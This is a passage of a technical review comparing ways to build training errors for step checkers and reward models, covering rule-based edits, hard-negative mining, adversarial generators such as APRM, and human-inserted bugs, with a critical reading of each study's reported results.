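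Qwen2.5 also recognised far more of its natural multiplication errors than gemma-3 did. Matching how often errors occur may therefore help, even though just including them in the training data does not. But Qwen2.5 was already much better at multiplication, getting 92% of its answers right before any training on errors, and that could explain the difference equally well.

A more basic problem is that the same wrong number can be harder for a model to detect when it is a natural error than when a program inserted it. The program inserts errors at random steps, most of which the model could do correctly, so the model can catch them by comparing the written result with its own. Natural errors occur at steps that the model, or in this experiment a close copy of it, gets wrong. If the model repeats the calculation and makes the same mistake, the two results match and it misses the error. Training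 on inserted errors would reward this comparison with near-perfect scores without revealing that it fails when the model repeats the mistake.

This explanation is an inference, but it fits Wu and colleagues' report that when a model recognised an error and failed to correct it, it almost always wrote the same wrong step again. The rate was lower for Qwen2.5 on multiplication, which repeated the step in 25% of failed corrections. The explanation does not account for everything, since Qwen2.5 did recognise 78% of its natural multiplication errors.

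Wu and colleagues added Sudoku because checking a move against the rules takes less work than finding one, which should have made the task easier. Recognition of natural errors still fell to 8%. But half of the inserted errors were illegal moves, and the other half were moves that the position didn't yet force. Without a coverage check, we can't rule out that the drop came from an ordinary mismatch between these errors and the model's own.

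The low rate of errors may have contributed too. A multiplication took seven steps, and the solutions averaged half an error each, so only about one step in 15 was wrong. A model trained on that mixture should flag a mistake only when the evidence is strong. However, weighting admissions of a mistake up to twice as heavily in the loss made little difference for Qwen2.5 on multiplication, which suggests that the low error rate was not the main cause.

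It is unclear how far the results apply to separate checkers, because Wu and colleagues trained models to correct themselves. A separate checker doesn't have to produce the right step, so the recognition rates matter more than the low correction rates. It can also be a different or stronger model than the one that wrote the answer, which makes it less likely to repeat the writer's mistakes. If the explanation above is right, developers have most reason to worry when the checker and the writer come from the same base model.

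Wu and colleagues also didn't count how often a model declared a mistake after a correct step, so there is no false-reject rate to compare with the recognition rates. And they didn't train a comparison model on natural errors, so their experiment shows that inserted errors transferred badly, but not how much better natural ones would have done. They suggest that training on natural errors is what makes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, better at teaching self-correction.

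### One logical error, carried through the argument

Chi and Wang trained separate step checkers and took more care to make the rest of the solution consistent with the error. They start with a chain of logical deductions that a symbolic prover has verified and put an error into one step. For example, if exactly one of A and B is true and A is false, B must be true, but the edited step concludes that B is false. The prover confirms that the false conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps, then recomputes the later steps as if that conclusion were true. A language model turns the correct and faulty chains into ordinary prose, using the same background story for both.

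The prover's guarantee doesn't cover every error. About a fifth of the 20,000 training examples contain structural faults, such as a skipped step, a circular argument or a rule applied backwards, and their conclusions may well be true. In one printed example, the faulty chain leaves out a step and still reaches the right result. That fifth also includes examples, 5.9% of the full set, in which a valid step merely repeats an earlier one. A checker trained on these labels will learn to reject some correct reasoning. The errors are also less varied than the 11 listed kinds suggest, since three kinds, all confusions between "and", "or" and "exactly one of", account for 54% of them.

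The test on naturally occurring errors was to find the first error in ProcessBench's mathematical solutions. Llama-3.1-8B had an average F1 of 4.1 before training, 10.0 after training on 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. The training data contained no mathematical derivations, so the improvement is some evidence that learning to check logic transfers to mathematics.

To see how low 19.2 is, consider a checker that guesses without reading the solution. It declares a solution of n steps correct with probability p, and otherwise names one of the steps at random. Its accuracy is p on correct solutions and (1 − p)/n on those with an error. The best choice, p = 1/(1 + √n), gives an F1 of

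2/(1 + √n)².

That is 19.1% for five-step solutions and 13.6% for eight-step ones. The untrained model scored lower than this guesser, presumably because it gave nearly the same verdict every time. Much of the rise from 4.1 could therefore come from more balanced verdicts, without any skill at finding errors.

Chi and Wang also used their checkers to choose the best of eight answers to logic questions. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, so the mistakes were natural. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 0.528 when the untrained model chose and 0.591 when the trained checker did. With Qwen-2.5-7B, it rose from 0.567 to 0.615. The trained checkers also did slightly better than the best existing checkers they tried, which scored 0.575 for Llama and 0.610 for Qwen.

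It is less clear whether the Llama checker beats a majority vote among the eight answers. Chi and Wang give the vote an average of 0.574, but their seven scores for it average 0.609, which is higher than the checker's 0.591. At least one printed score must be wrong, because the vote has an accuracy of 0.720 on a dataset about the order of events, where only 0.604 of the questions had any correct answer among the eight. For Qwen, the figures are consistent and the checker clearly beats the vote, by 0.615 to 0.540.

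The experiment does not compare these negatives with other kinds. A fair comparison would train one copy of the same model on 20,000 logical chains with random wrong steps or mistakes made by a language model, and another copy on edited chains without the recomputed steps. The current evidence shows that training on the data is better than no training, which is a low standard, but not whether the careful construction was worth the effort.

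The inserted errors are at least not trivial to find. Chi and Wang tested current general-purpose models on 100 of their chains. Gemini 3.1 found the first error in 82.5% of them and GPT-5 in 57.5%. Some of those misses may reflect debatable labels, such as those on the repeated steps.

### Wrong steps from planning problems

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, provide some of the missing comparisons, though their negatives are not one-edit. They use planning problems, such as restacking blocks or delivering parcels, in which a solver must find a series of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. At each point along the best plan, a program draws several random actions and a planner scores each one. An impossible action gets 0, one that makes the goal unreachable gets 0.25, one that needs undoing gets 0.5, a valid detour gets 0.75 and a step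 on a best plan gets 1. This produced almost a million labelled steps from 14,714 problems without human labelling.

Pisano and Navigli trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the planning data alone, on the human-labelled PRM800K, on the automatically labelled Math-Shepherd, and on mixtures of the planning data with each of the other two datasets. One of the tests, PRMBench, takes its solutions from PRM800K, so they didn't use it to test checkers trained on that dataset.

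| Training data | Planning test | PRMBench (inserted errors) | ProcessBench (natural errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 91.3 | 61.4 | 18.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | 2.9 | 54.0 | 30.4 |
| Math-Shepherd and planning | 89.3 | 61.0 | 44.0 |
| PRM800K | 54.6 | not tested | 60.6 |
| PRM800K and planning | 90.8 | not tested | 62.9 |

The checker trained only on planning data beats the one trained on Math-Shepherd on PRMBench, which uses inserted errors, but loses to it on ProcessBench, which uses natural ones. Both benchmarks consist of mathematical solutions, though they define their scores differently. A developer who compared the training sets only on inserted errors would have picked the one that does worse on natural errors.

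Its ProcessBench score of 18.4 is close to the 19.2 from Chi and Wang's logical chains, and to what blind guessing can achieve. Pisano and Navigli trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model the same size as Chi and Wang's, on PRM800K, and it scored 46.9. The comparison favours PRM800K, which has about 350,000 examples and is about mathematics, but the gap is large.

Planning data was more useful as an addition. Pisano and Navigli report an average relative gain of 13.4% on ProcessBench over four checkers, mostly from the one that started weakest. F1 rose by 13.6 points for Math-Shepherd, 2.3 and 2.4 for the two checkers trained on PRM800K, and 0.1 for a strong existing checker. Adding planning data to PRM800K helped on the easier problems but slightly lowered scores on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The mixture helped more outside mathematics. On MR-Ben, which also covers subjects such as biology, medicine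 and logic, it raised the Qwen checker's average from 30.9 to 36.8.

Some of the gain over Math-Shepherd alone may come from the checker rejecting more often. The checker trained only on Math-Shepherd accepted nearly everything. On Omni-MATH, it located 4.0% of first errors and accepted 96.7% of correct solutions. With planning data added, it located 13.6% and accepted 79.7%. A stricter threshold might have had a similar effect without new data. The mixed training sets were also twice as large, and Pisano and Navigli didn't test the effect of adding the same amount of other data.

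### Errors from frontier models

ProcessBench's solutions come from older models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were leading models at the time, to 80 recent olympiad problems. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, marking a step wrong if it was false, poorly justified or dependent on an earlier mistake.

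Checkers that do well on ProcessBench did badly here. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a step checker trained for mathematics, fell from 78.3 to 37.3 on the same task of finding the first error. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench in Pisano and Navigli's tests but 32.5 here. A guesser has to pick the right step, and the solutions average about nine steps, for which the guessing formula gives 12.5. Pandit and colleagues put random guessing at 50 and call such scores worse than random, which is too harsh.

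The weaker checkers failed by accepting too many wrong steps. When Pandit and colleagues ranked the general-purpose language models they tested from strongest to weakest, the share of wrong steps they caught fell towards zero, while the share of correct steps they accepted approached 100%. The strongest checker, GPT-5, scored 69.7 when asked for the first error and 75.7 when asked to judge every step. These results date from October 2025, and newer models would probably score higher.

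Training a checker on digit swaps and flipped signs may prepare it poorly for the mistakes that models really make. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality holds at a single point and then used it as though it held everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. An open-source checker accepted both steps. Both proofs are missing an argument, so correcting a single symbol would not fix them.

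A developer could still make negatives like these from correct proofs, by deleting one case or replacing a general argument with a single example. These edits remove more text than changing a digit does, so the correct answers would also have to include shortened proofs to keep the checker from learning to judge proofs by length. Pandit and colleagues didn't train any checkers, and none of the step checkers they tested is known to have trained on one-edit negatives. Their benchmark would be a suitable test for a checker trained that way.

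### The results side by side

The studies measure different things, so their scores are not comparable from row to row.

| Study | Inserted error | Natural test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and Durrett | Swapped name, number or pronoun, or added negation | 500 XSum summaries | 51–54% balanced accuracy, against 66–79% after training on 2,000 human-labelled summaries |
| Richter and Wehrheim | One token, chosen by a language model | Real code | Better than training on randomly chosen tokens |
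| Wu and colleagues | Six kinds of arithmetic slip; illegal or unforced Sudoku moves | Errors from a copy of the same model | Recognition fell from 100% to 78%, 83% to 20% and 94% to 8% |
| Chi and Wang | One logical error, with later steps recomputed | ProcessBench; best of eight answers to logic questions | F1 rose from 4.1 to 19.2 and selection accuracy from 0.528 to 0.591; no control with other negatives |
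| Pisano and Navigli | Random planning actions, not one-edit | ProcessBench | F1 of 18.4 alone; adding them raised Math-Shepherd from 30.4 to 44.0 and PRM800K from 60.6 to 62.9 |
| Pandit and colleagues | None (test set only) | Olympiad solutions by three frontier models | A leading step checker scored 37.3, against 78.3 on ProcessBench |

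## Taking near misses from models instead of edits

An edited answer has a nearly certain label, but training on inserted errors transfers poorly to natural ones, as Wu and colleagues found with arithmetic and Sudoku. Developers can instead collect wrong answers from a model that wasn't asked to make mistakes, train a second model to write misleading answers, or pay people to insert mistakes by hand. All of these cost more than editing by rule, and some make the labels less certain.

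### Mining solutions that the checker wrongly accepts

Hard-negative mining, the old method from face detection, works for written solutions too:

1. A model writes many solutions to each problem.
2. A program compares the final answers with a key and sets aside the wrong ones.
3. The current checker scores these, and the developer keeps the ones with the highest scores.
4. People or a stronger model label the steps, and the developer retrains the checker.

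Mining targets whichever shortcut the checker is using. Suppose a checker for 1234 × 5678 looks only at the last digit, and the pool consists of random numbers. Mining keeps wrong numbers that end in 2, so the last digit no longer distinguishes them from the correct product. If the checker switches to remainders modulo 9, the next round keeps wrong numbers that pass both checks. About one random number in 990 passes these two checks and a check modulo 11, so mining can even discourage the modulo 11 check, which one-digit edits can't do.

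Finding each such negative takes roughly 990 samples. Mining generally takes more samples as the checker improves. If half of a model's answers are wrong and the checker accepts 10% of the wrong ones, a developer needs 20 answers to find one mistake worth keeping, or 200 if the checker accepts only 1%.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used mining to build most of PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset behind several of the step checkers above. They looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which have a wrong final answer but a high score from the current step checker. The checker must have misscored at least one step in each of these, whereas an obvious error would waste a labeller's time. Labellers marked the steps up to the first wrong one. The team repeated this for ten rounds, retraining the checker between rounds.

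Mining lowered the share of solutions that ended correctly to 13.2% in these rounds, from 85.1% in a small earlier phase that didn't use it. The data can still train a step checker because 74.1% of the individual steps were correct. Lightman and colleagues considered the set too biased towards wrong answers to train a checker of whole solutions on it alone.

Lightman and colleagues measured the benefit of mining in a smaller experiment, in which their largest step checker replaced the human labellers. A small checker, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 more solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen for training, 80% were the highest-scoring wrong ones and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. They tested how often the trained checkers picked a correct solution out of 500, and estimate that choosing training solutions at random would take about 2.6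 times as many labelled solutions as mining to get the same result.

This is a fair comparison on natural errors, since both training sets came from the same model and had the same labeller, but it doesn't compare mined errors with edited ones. The benefit seemed to shrink at 200 solutions per problem, perhaps because taking a fifth of the pool left less variety to choose from. Retraining the small checker between rounds was unstable and brought no further improvement, for reasons that Lightman and colleagues couldn't identify.

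Mining also concentrates labelling mistakes. If the program marks a correct solution wrong, for example because it gives a decimal instead of a fraction, a good checker will still give that solution a high score. Suppose the program marks 1,000 solutions wrong and 10 of them are correct. If the checker gives high scores to 80% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, the mined set will contain 8 correct solutions and about 20 wrong ones, so the share of false labels rises from 1% to 29%. Human labellers can catch these mistakes, but a developer who relies on the answer key will train the checker to reject correct solutions.

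In a later paper, *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) use a program to find near-correct solutions that are confident but have structural or numerical flaws, then train the solver to prefer better ones. They don't train a checker, so their results provide little evidence of how well one would learn from such solutions.

### Training a generator to fool the checker

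Mining has to wait for a model to make a useful mistake. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a second model to produce such mistakes on demand. Their method, APRM, uses two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The generator rewrites a correct step from a solution in the MATH dataset, and the step checker judges the result after seeing the problem and the solution so far. Both learn by reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

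| Rewritten step | Checker's verdict | Generator's reward | Checker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | wrong | −1 | −1 |

The penalty in the last two rows discourages harmless rewrites, but it can also discourage subtle errors. Suppose a subtle kind of rewrite is wrong 60% of the time, and the checker accepts half of the wrong ones. The generator's average reward is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. A blunt kind of rewrite that is always wrong, and that the checker accepts 10% of the time, averages +0.1, so training favours the blunt kind.

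APRM uses a set of programs to check whether a rewritten step is really wrong. The rewrite must be between half and twice as long as the original, fairly similar in meaning, and within a limited edit distance. The programs then compare the two steps algebraically and numerically, where possible, and look for illegal operations, theorems whose conditions aren't met, and inconsistent units.

A rewritten step can differ from the original and still be correct, so comparing the two isn't enough to check the rewrite. For example, if the original step derives 2x = 6 from x = 3, a rewrite could correctly derive x² = 9 instead. Labelling that rewrite "wrong" would create the same kind of false negative as a harmless edit. As printed, the final rule appears to require every check to find a fault. That would exclude ordinary arithmetic slips, which have no faulty units, so the actual program must be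 less strict. Juneja and colleagues don't report how often the program's labels are wrong.

Several measures keep the two models in balance. Each trains for five updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the steps the checker trains on are correct ones from the dataset, and the other half are errors from current and past versions of the generator. Without the older errors, the checker could forget how to catch them, just as a checker trained only on wrong products ending in 2 gets no training signal for checking the last digit. A penalty keeps both models close to their starting point, and a bonus for varied output discourages the generator from repeating one kind of error. The optimiser uses the previous gradient to dampen cycles in which each model keeps undoing the other's last adjustment.

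Juneja and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this game converges to an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The proof doesn't cover the weights of real networks, and they don't claim to have found the equilibrium.

The contest may also reduce traces of the rewriting. The correct steps come from the dataset and the wrong ones from Llama, so the checker could first learn to recognise Llama's style. But the generator would then lose reward for writing in that style, and training would push it towards the style of the dataset. A fixed set of edits doesn't adapt like this. A blind test on the generated steps would show whether the traces had been reduced.

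One example shows how the errors change during training. The faces of a die are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The problem asks for the probability of rolling a 2 next. Early in training, the generator miscounts the odd faces. Later, it correctly finds a probability of 1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then takes the plain average, 1/4. The correct answer is 2/9, because an odd first roll happens only one time in three. A program that replaces digits would be very unlikely to produce this mistake. (One rewrite from the middle of training has so little wording in common with the correct step that it could hardly have met the stated limit on edit distance.)

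#### What the reported gains show

Juneja and colleagues tested APRM by using it to guide four other models through five sets of mathematics problems, so the errors it had to detect were natural. They report that solver accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than with ReST-MCTS, the strongest existing step checker they tested. The gain was 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of problems unlike the training data.

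Their results table doesn't support either figure. The average gain across its 20 pairs of scores is 2.3 points, and the gain on JEEBench is 3.1. The 5.3 may be for OlympiadBench, where the average gain is 5.2. On MATH500, the test closest to the training data, APRM did slightly worse than ReST-MCTS.

The paper also says that older step checkers become less useful as solvers get larger, citing a loss of 7.6 points with Gemma-3-27B as the solver. That loss is based on a printed average of 72.6 for ReST-MCTS, but the five individual scores average 79.9. With the correct average, ReST-MCTS beats the prompting method in that comparison by 2.2 points.

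APRM also worked better than ReST-MCTS as a source of rewards. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% on MATH500 when it trained on APRM's scores, 83.0% with ReST-MCTS and 80.0% with rewards for the final answer alone. Training APRM took 72 GPU hours, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS.

None of the ablations compares the trained generator with fixed edits. They remove the bonus for varied output, the special optimiser, or both. Removing both lowers average accuracy on three benchmarks from 84.7% to 77.9% with the solver GPT-OSS-20B, below the 81.3% for ReST-MCTS, so the gain depends on keeping the game stable. The table includes a baseline called "Hard Neg.", which APRM beats by 3.3 points with one solver and 5.6 with another, but the paper never explains how its negatives were made. A proper comparison would train the same checker on an equal number of rule-based edits to the same MATH steps.

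APRM still missed some errors in the use of theorems. In one solution, GPT-OSS-120B applied a test for alternating series to a series that doesn't alternate, and APRM accepted it. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator has trouble producing this kind of mistake. If so, a stronger generator should help, and in their experiments a larger generator did improve results more than a larger checker. Hard2Verify's olympiad proofs contain similar errors.

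*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes an earlier contest in which one model writes solutions to grade-school math problems and another judges them. The main aim is to make solutions easier to check, since they can become less clear as performance improves. According to the paper's conclusion, future versions should need few or no correctness labels. APRM's programs are one attempt to avoid human labels, but they still need a correct step to start from.

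### Paying people to insert bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had people make the edits. They trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that comments on code instead of giving it a score. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into an answer written by ChatGPT and described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractor also ran an existing critic on the code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce this rule strictly, but report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

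The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict their rankings, and CriticGPT trained on its scores. The recorded bug made ranking easier because the contractors already knew what a good critique should mention.

McAleese and colleagues trained other models to tell altered code from unaltered code, to test whether the bugs were too easy to detect. Small models struggled, but accuracy rose steadily with size. This test can't show whether the models detected traces of the editing or the bugs, since a larger model may be better at finding bugs.

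Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, but 63% of the time on code with natural bugs. This difference isn't a clean measure of poor transfer from inserted to natural bugs. A person had already caught the natural bugs, so human reviewers should do better on them however the model was trained. Raters also judged the whole critique, including its style, so a preference doesn't show that the critique found the bug.

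The better evidence is that critics trained only on critiques of unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters agreed less often when they had no known bug to refer to, which made the reward model worse. Inserted bugs may therefore have helped mainly by making the ratings more reliable. The comparison used GPT-4 to imitate the human raters, and the paper gives no figures for it.

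CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working alone reported the fewest invented problems or minor quibbles, followed by people working with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and finally ChatGPT without the special training. McAleese and colleagues say the rate for their method is "still quite high". Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, much as a stricter checker makes fewer false accepts and more false rejects.

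McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT was therefore useful for choosing which answers to review again, although about three quarters of its reports didn't lead to a much lower rating.

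McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs were quite different from natural ones. They suggest training models to insert realistic bugs instead, which is close to what APRM does for mathematics. Their own method needed several months of data collection and contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python.

### Teaching a checker to find a model's own mistakes

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) trains a checker on the writer's own attempts to stop it from repeating the writer's mistakes. The method relies on the fact that a model can often find a flaw when it has a reference solution to compare with, even if it can't find it without one.

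One copy of Qwen3-8B receives a problem, an attempt and the reference solution, and serves as the teacher. A second copy receives only the problem and the attempt, and learns to match the teacher's verdicts and explanations. It also gets a reward when its verdict agrees with the answer key. After training, it works without reference solutions.

Wu and Raghunathan tested the checker by having Qwen3-8B revise its answer each time the checker rejected it. On hard mathematics problems, 27.4% of final answers were correct with the trained checker and 20.6% with an untrained one. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 1.5% without a checker, 2.1% with an untrained checker and 21.0% with the trained one. A trained checker with half as many parameters reached 26.4% on the mathematics problems.

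Training the checker only to give the right verdict helped very little. Wu and Raghunathan argue that an answer key can teach a checker that an attempt is wrong but not where the flaw is. They ran the loop with perfect verdicts to isolate the value of the explanations. On the hard mathematics problems, the trained checker's comments then led to accuracy 3.2 points higher than the untrained checker's comments did. The location of the error in a one-edit negative is known without extra labeling, which may be an advantage over mined answers with no step labels. But the experiment didn't include edits, so it doesn't show how the two would compare.

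#### Learning to dismiss false accusations

A checker for research proofs must avoid discarding the few valid ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) divides proof checking between two models. The first splits a proof into parts and lists possible errors. The second, called the validator, reads the whole proof and decides whether each proposed error is real and serious. The system rejects a proof if the validator confirms any error.

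Only the validator needs training, which uses 1,687 proposed errors. Of these, 903 come from valid proofs, so none can be serious enough to invalidate the proof. They play much the same role as hard positives, because each pairs a correct proof with a plausible reason to reject it. The other 784 come from invalid proofs. Errors proposed for an invalid proof can also be false, so Nie and colleagues gave the untrained validator a reference answer and had it judge each one five times. They kept those it judged serious at least three times. They also removed easy examples, which the untrained validator judged correctly all five times.

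The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method caught while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. All three methods use the model gpt-oss-120b.

| Test set | Votes on the whole proof | Proposed errors, untrained validator | Proposed errors, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

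Most of the improvement comes from dividing the task, which requires no training. If one candidate proof in ten were valid, then at the rates for FirstProof-Eval, an expert would have to read about seven accepted proofs for each valid one with simple voting, and about four and a half with the trained validator.

Training helped most on Putnam100, but that test may contain a shortcut. Its valid proofs are official solutions, while its invalid ones were all written by language models. If the Putnam part of the training data was collected in the same way, the validator could learn to reject reported errors in proofs that read like official solutions. Training brought no gain on Hard2Verify, where all the proofs come from language models. Nie and colleagues explain that result differently. They say the validator was already confirming nearly every real error that the first model had found.

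The test sets are also small. Putnam100 has 50 valid proofs, Hard2Verify has 37 and FirstProof-Eval has 35, so the 5% limit allows two false rejects in Putnam100 and one in each of the others. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds for these results on the test proofs. When they instead chose a threshold on separate Putnam proofs, the untrained system caught 77.6% of the invalid proofs in Putnam100 and rejected 4% of the valid ones.

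Checking the labels helped somewhat. Without the five votes on errors from invalid proofs, the trained validator caught 84.8% of invalid proofs in Putnam100 instead of 89.6%, and 60.0% in FirstProof-Eval instead of 62.3%. Nie and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing easy examples, so it's unclear whether that step helped.

### Choosing a source of errors

The methods differ in how sure a developer can be that an error is real, how closely the errors resemble natural ones, how much they cost to produce, and what happens when the model being checked improves.

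| Source | Certainty of the label | Realism | Cost | As the model improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits by rule | high if a program can test the result | often low | very little | the errors stay the same |
| Mining | high with a reliable answer key, but steps need separate labels | natural errors | many samples for each error kept | new samples reflect its new mistakes |
| Trained generator | depends on the programs that judge the rewrites | not measured directly | joint training of two models | the errors adapt to the checker |
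| Insertion by people | high, because the editor records the bug | different from natural errors | skilled work on every example | people must insert new bugs |

Natural errors are often harder to label than the table suggests. Nie and colleagues rechecked the experts' labels in Hard2Verify and found that 5 of the 42 solutions marked valid were invalid. One of these proofs assumed that any division of a rectangle into smaller rectangles consists of parallel strips, which a simple drawing disproves.

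The last column matters because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch, as Zhou and colleagues found. Mining adapts to both the model and the checker, since the current model writes the solutions and the current checker selects among them. APRM's generator adapts only to the checker. It learns which errors the checker misses, but its reward doesn't require those errors to resemble the ones made by the model being checked. The generator could therefore become very good at producing errors that the checker misses but no solver makes. Juneja and colleagues' results on natural errors suggest that this didn't happen to a damaging extent, at least with the solvers they tested.

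A developer could also combine mining with editing by correcting a natural mistake. PRM800K, for example, marks the first wrong step in each faulty solution. Replacing that step with a correct one and recomputing the rest would give a correct solution that closely matches the faulty one. The faulty solution would be a near miss containing an error that a model made. The developer would need to check the corrections for mistakes and traces of editing. None of these studies tried this, and none compared its training errors with the same number of rule-made edits.
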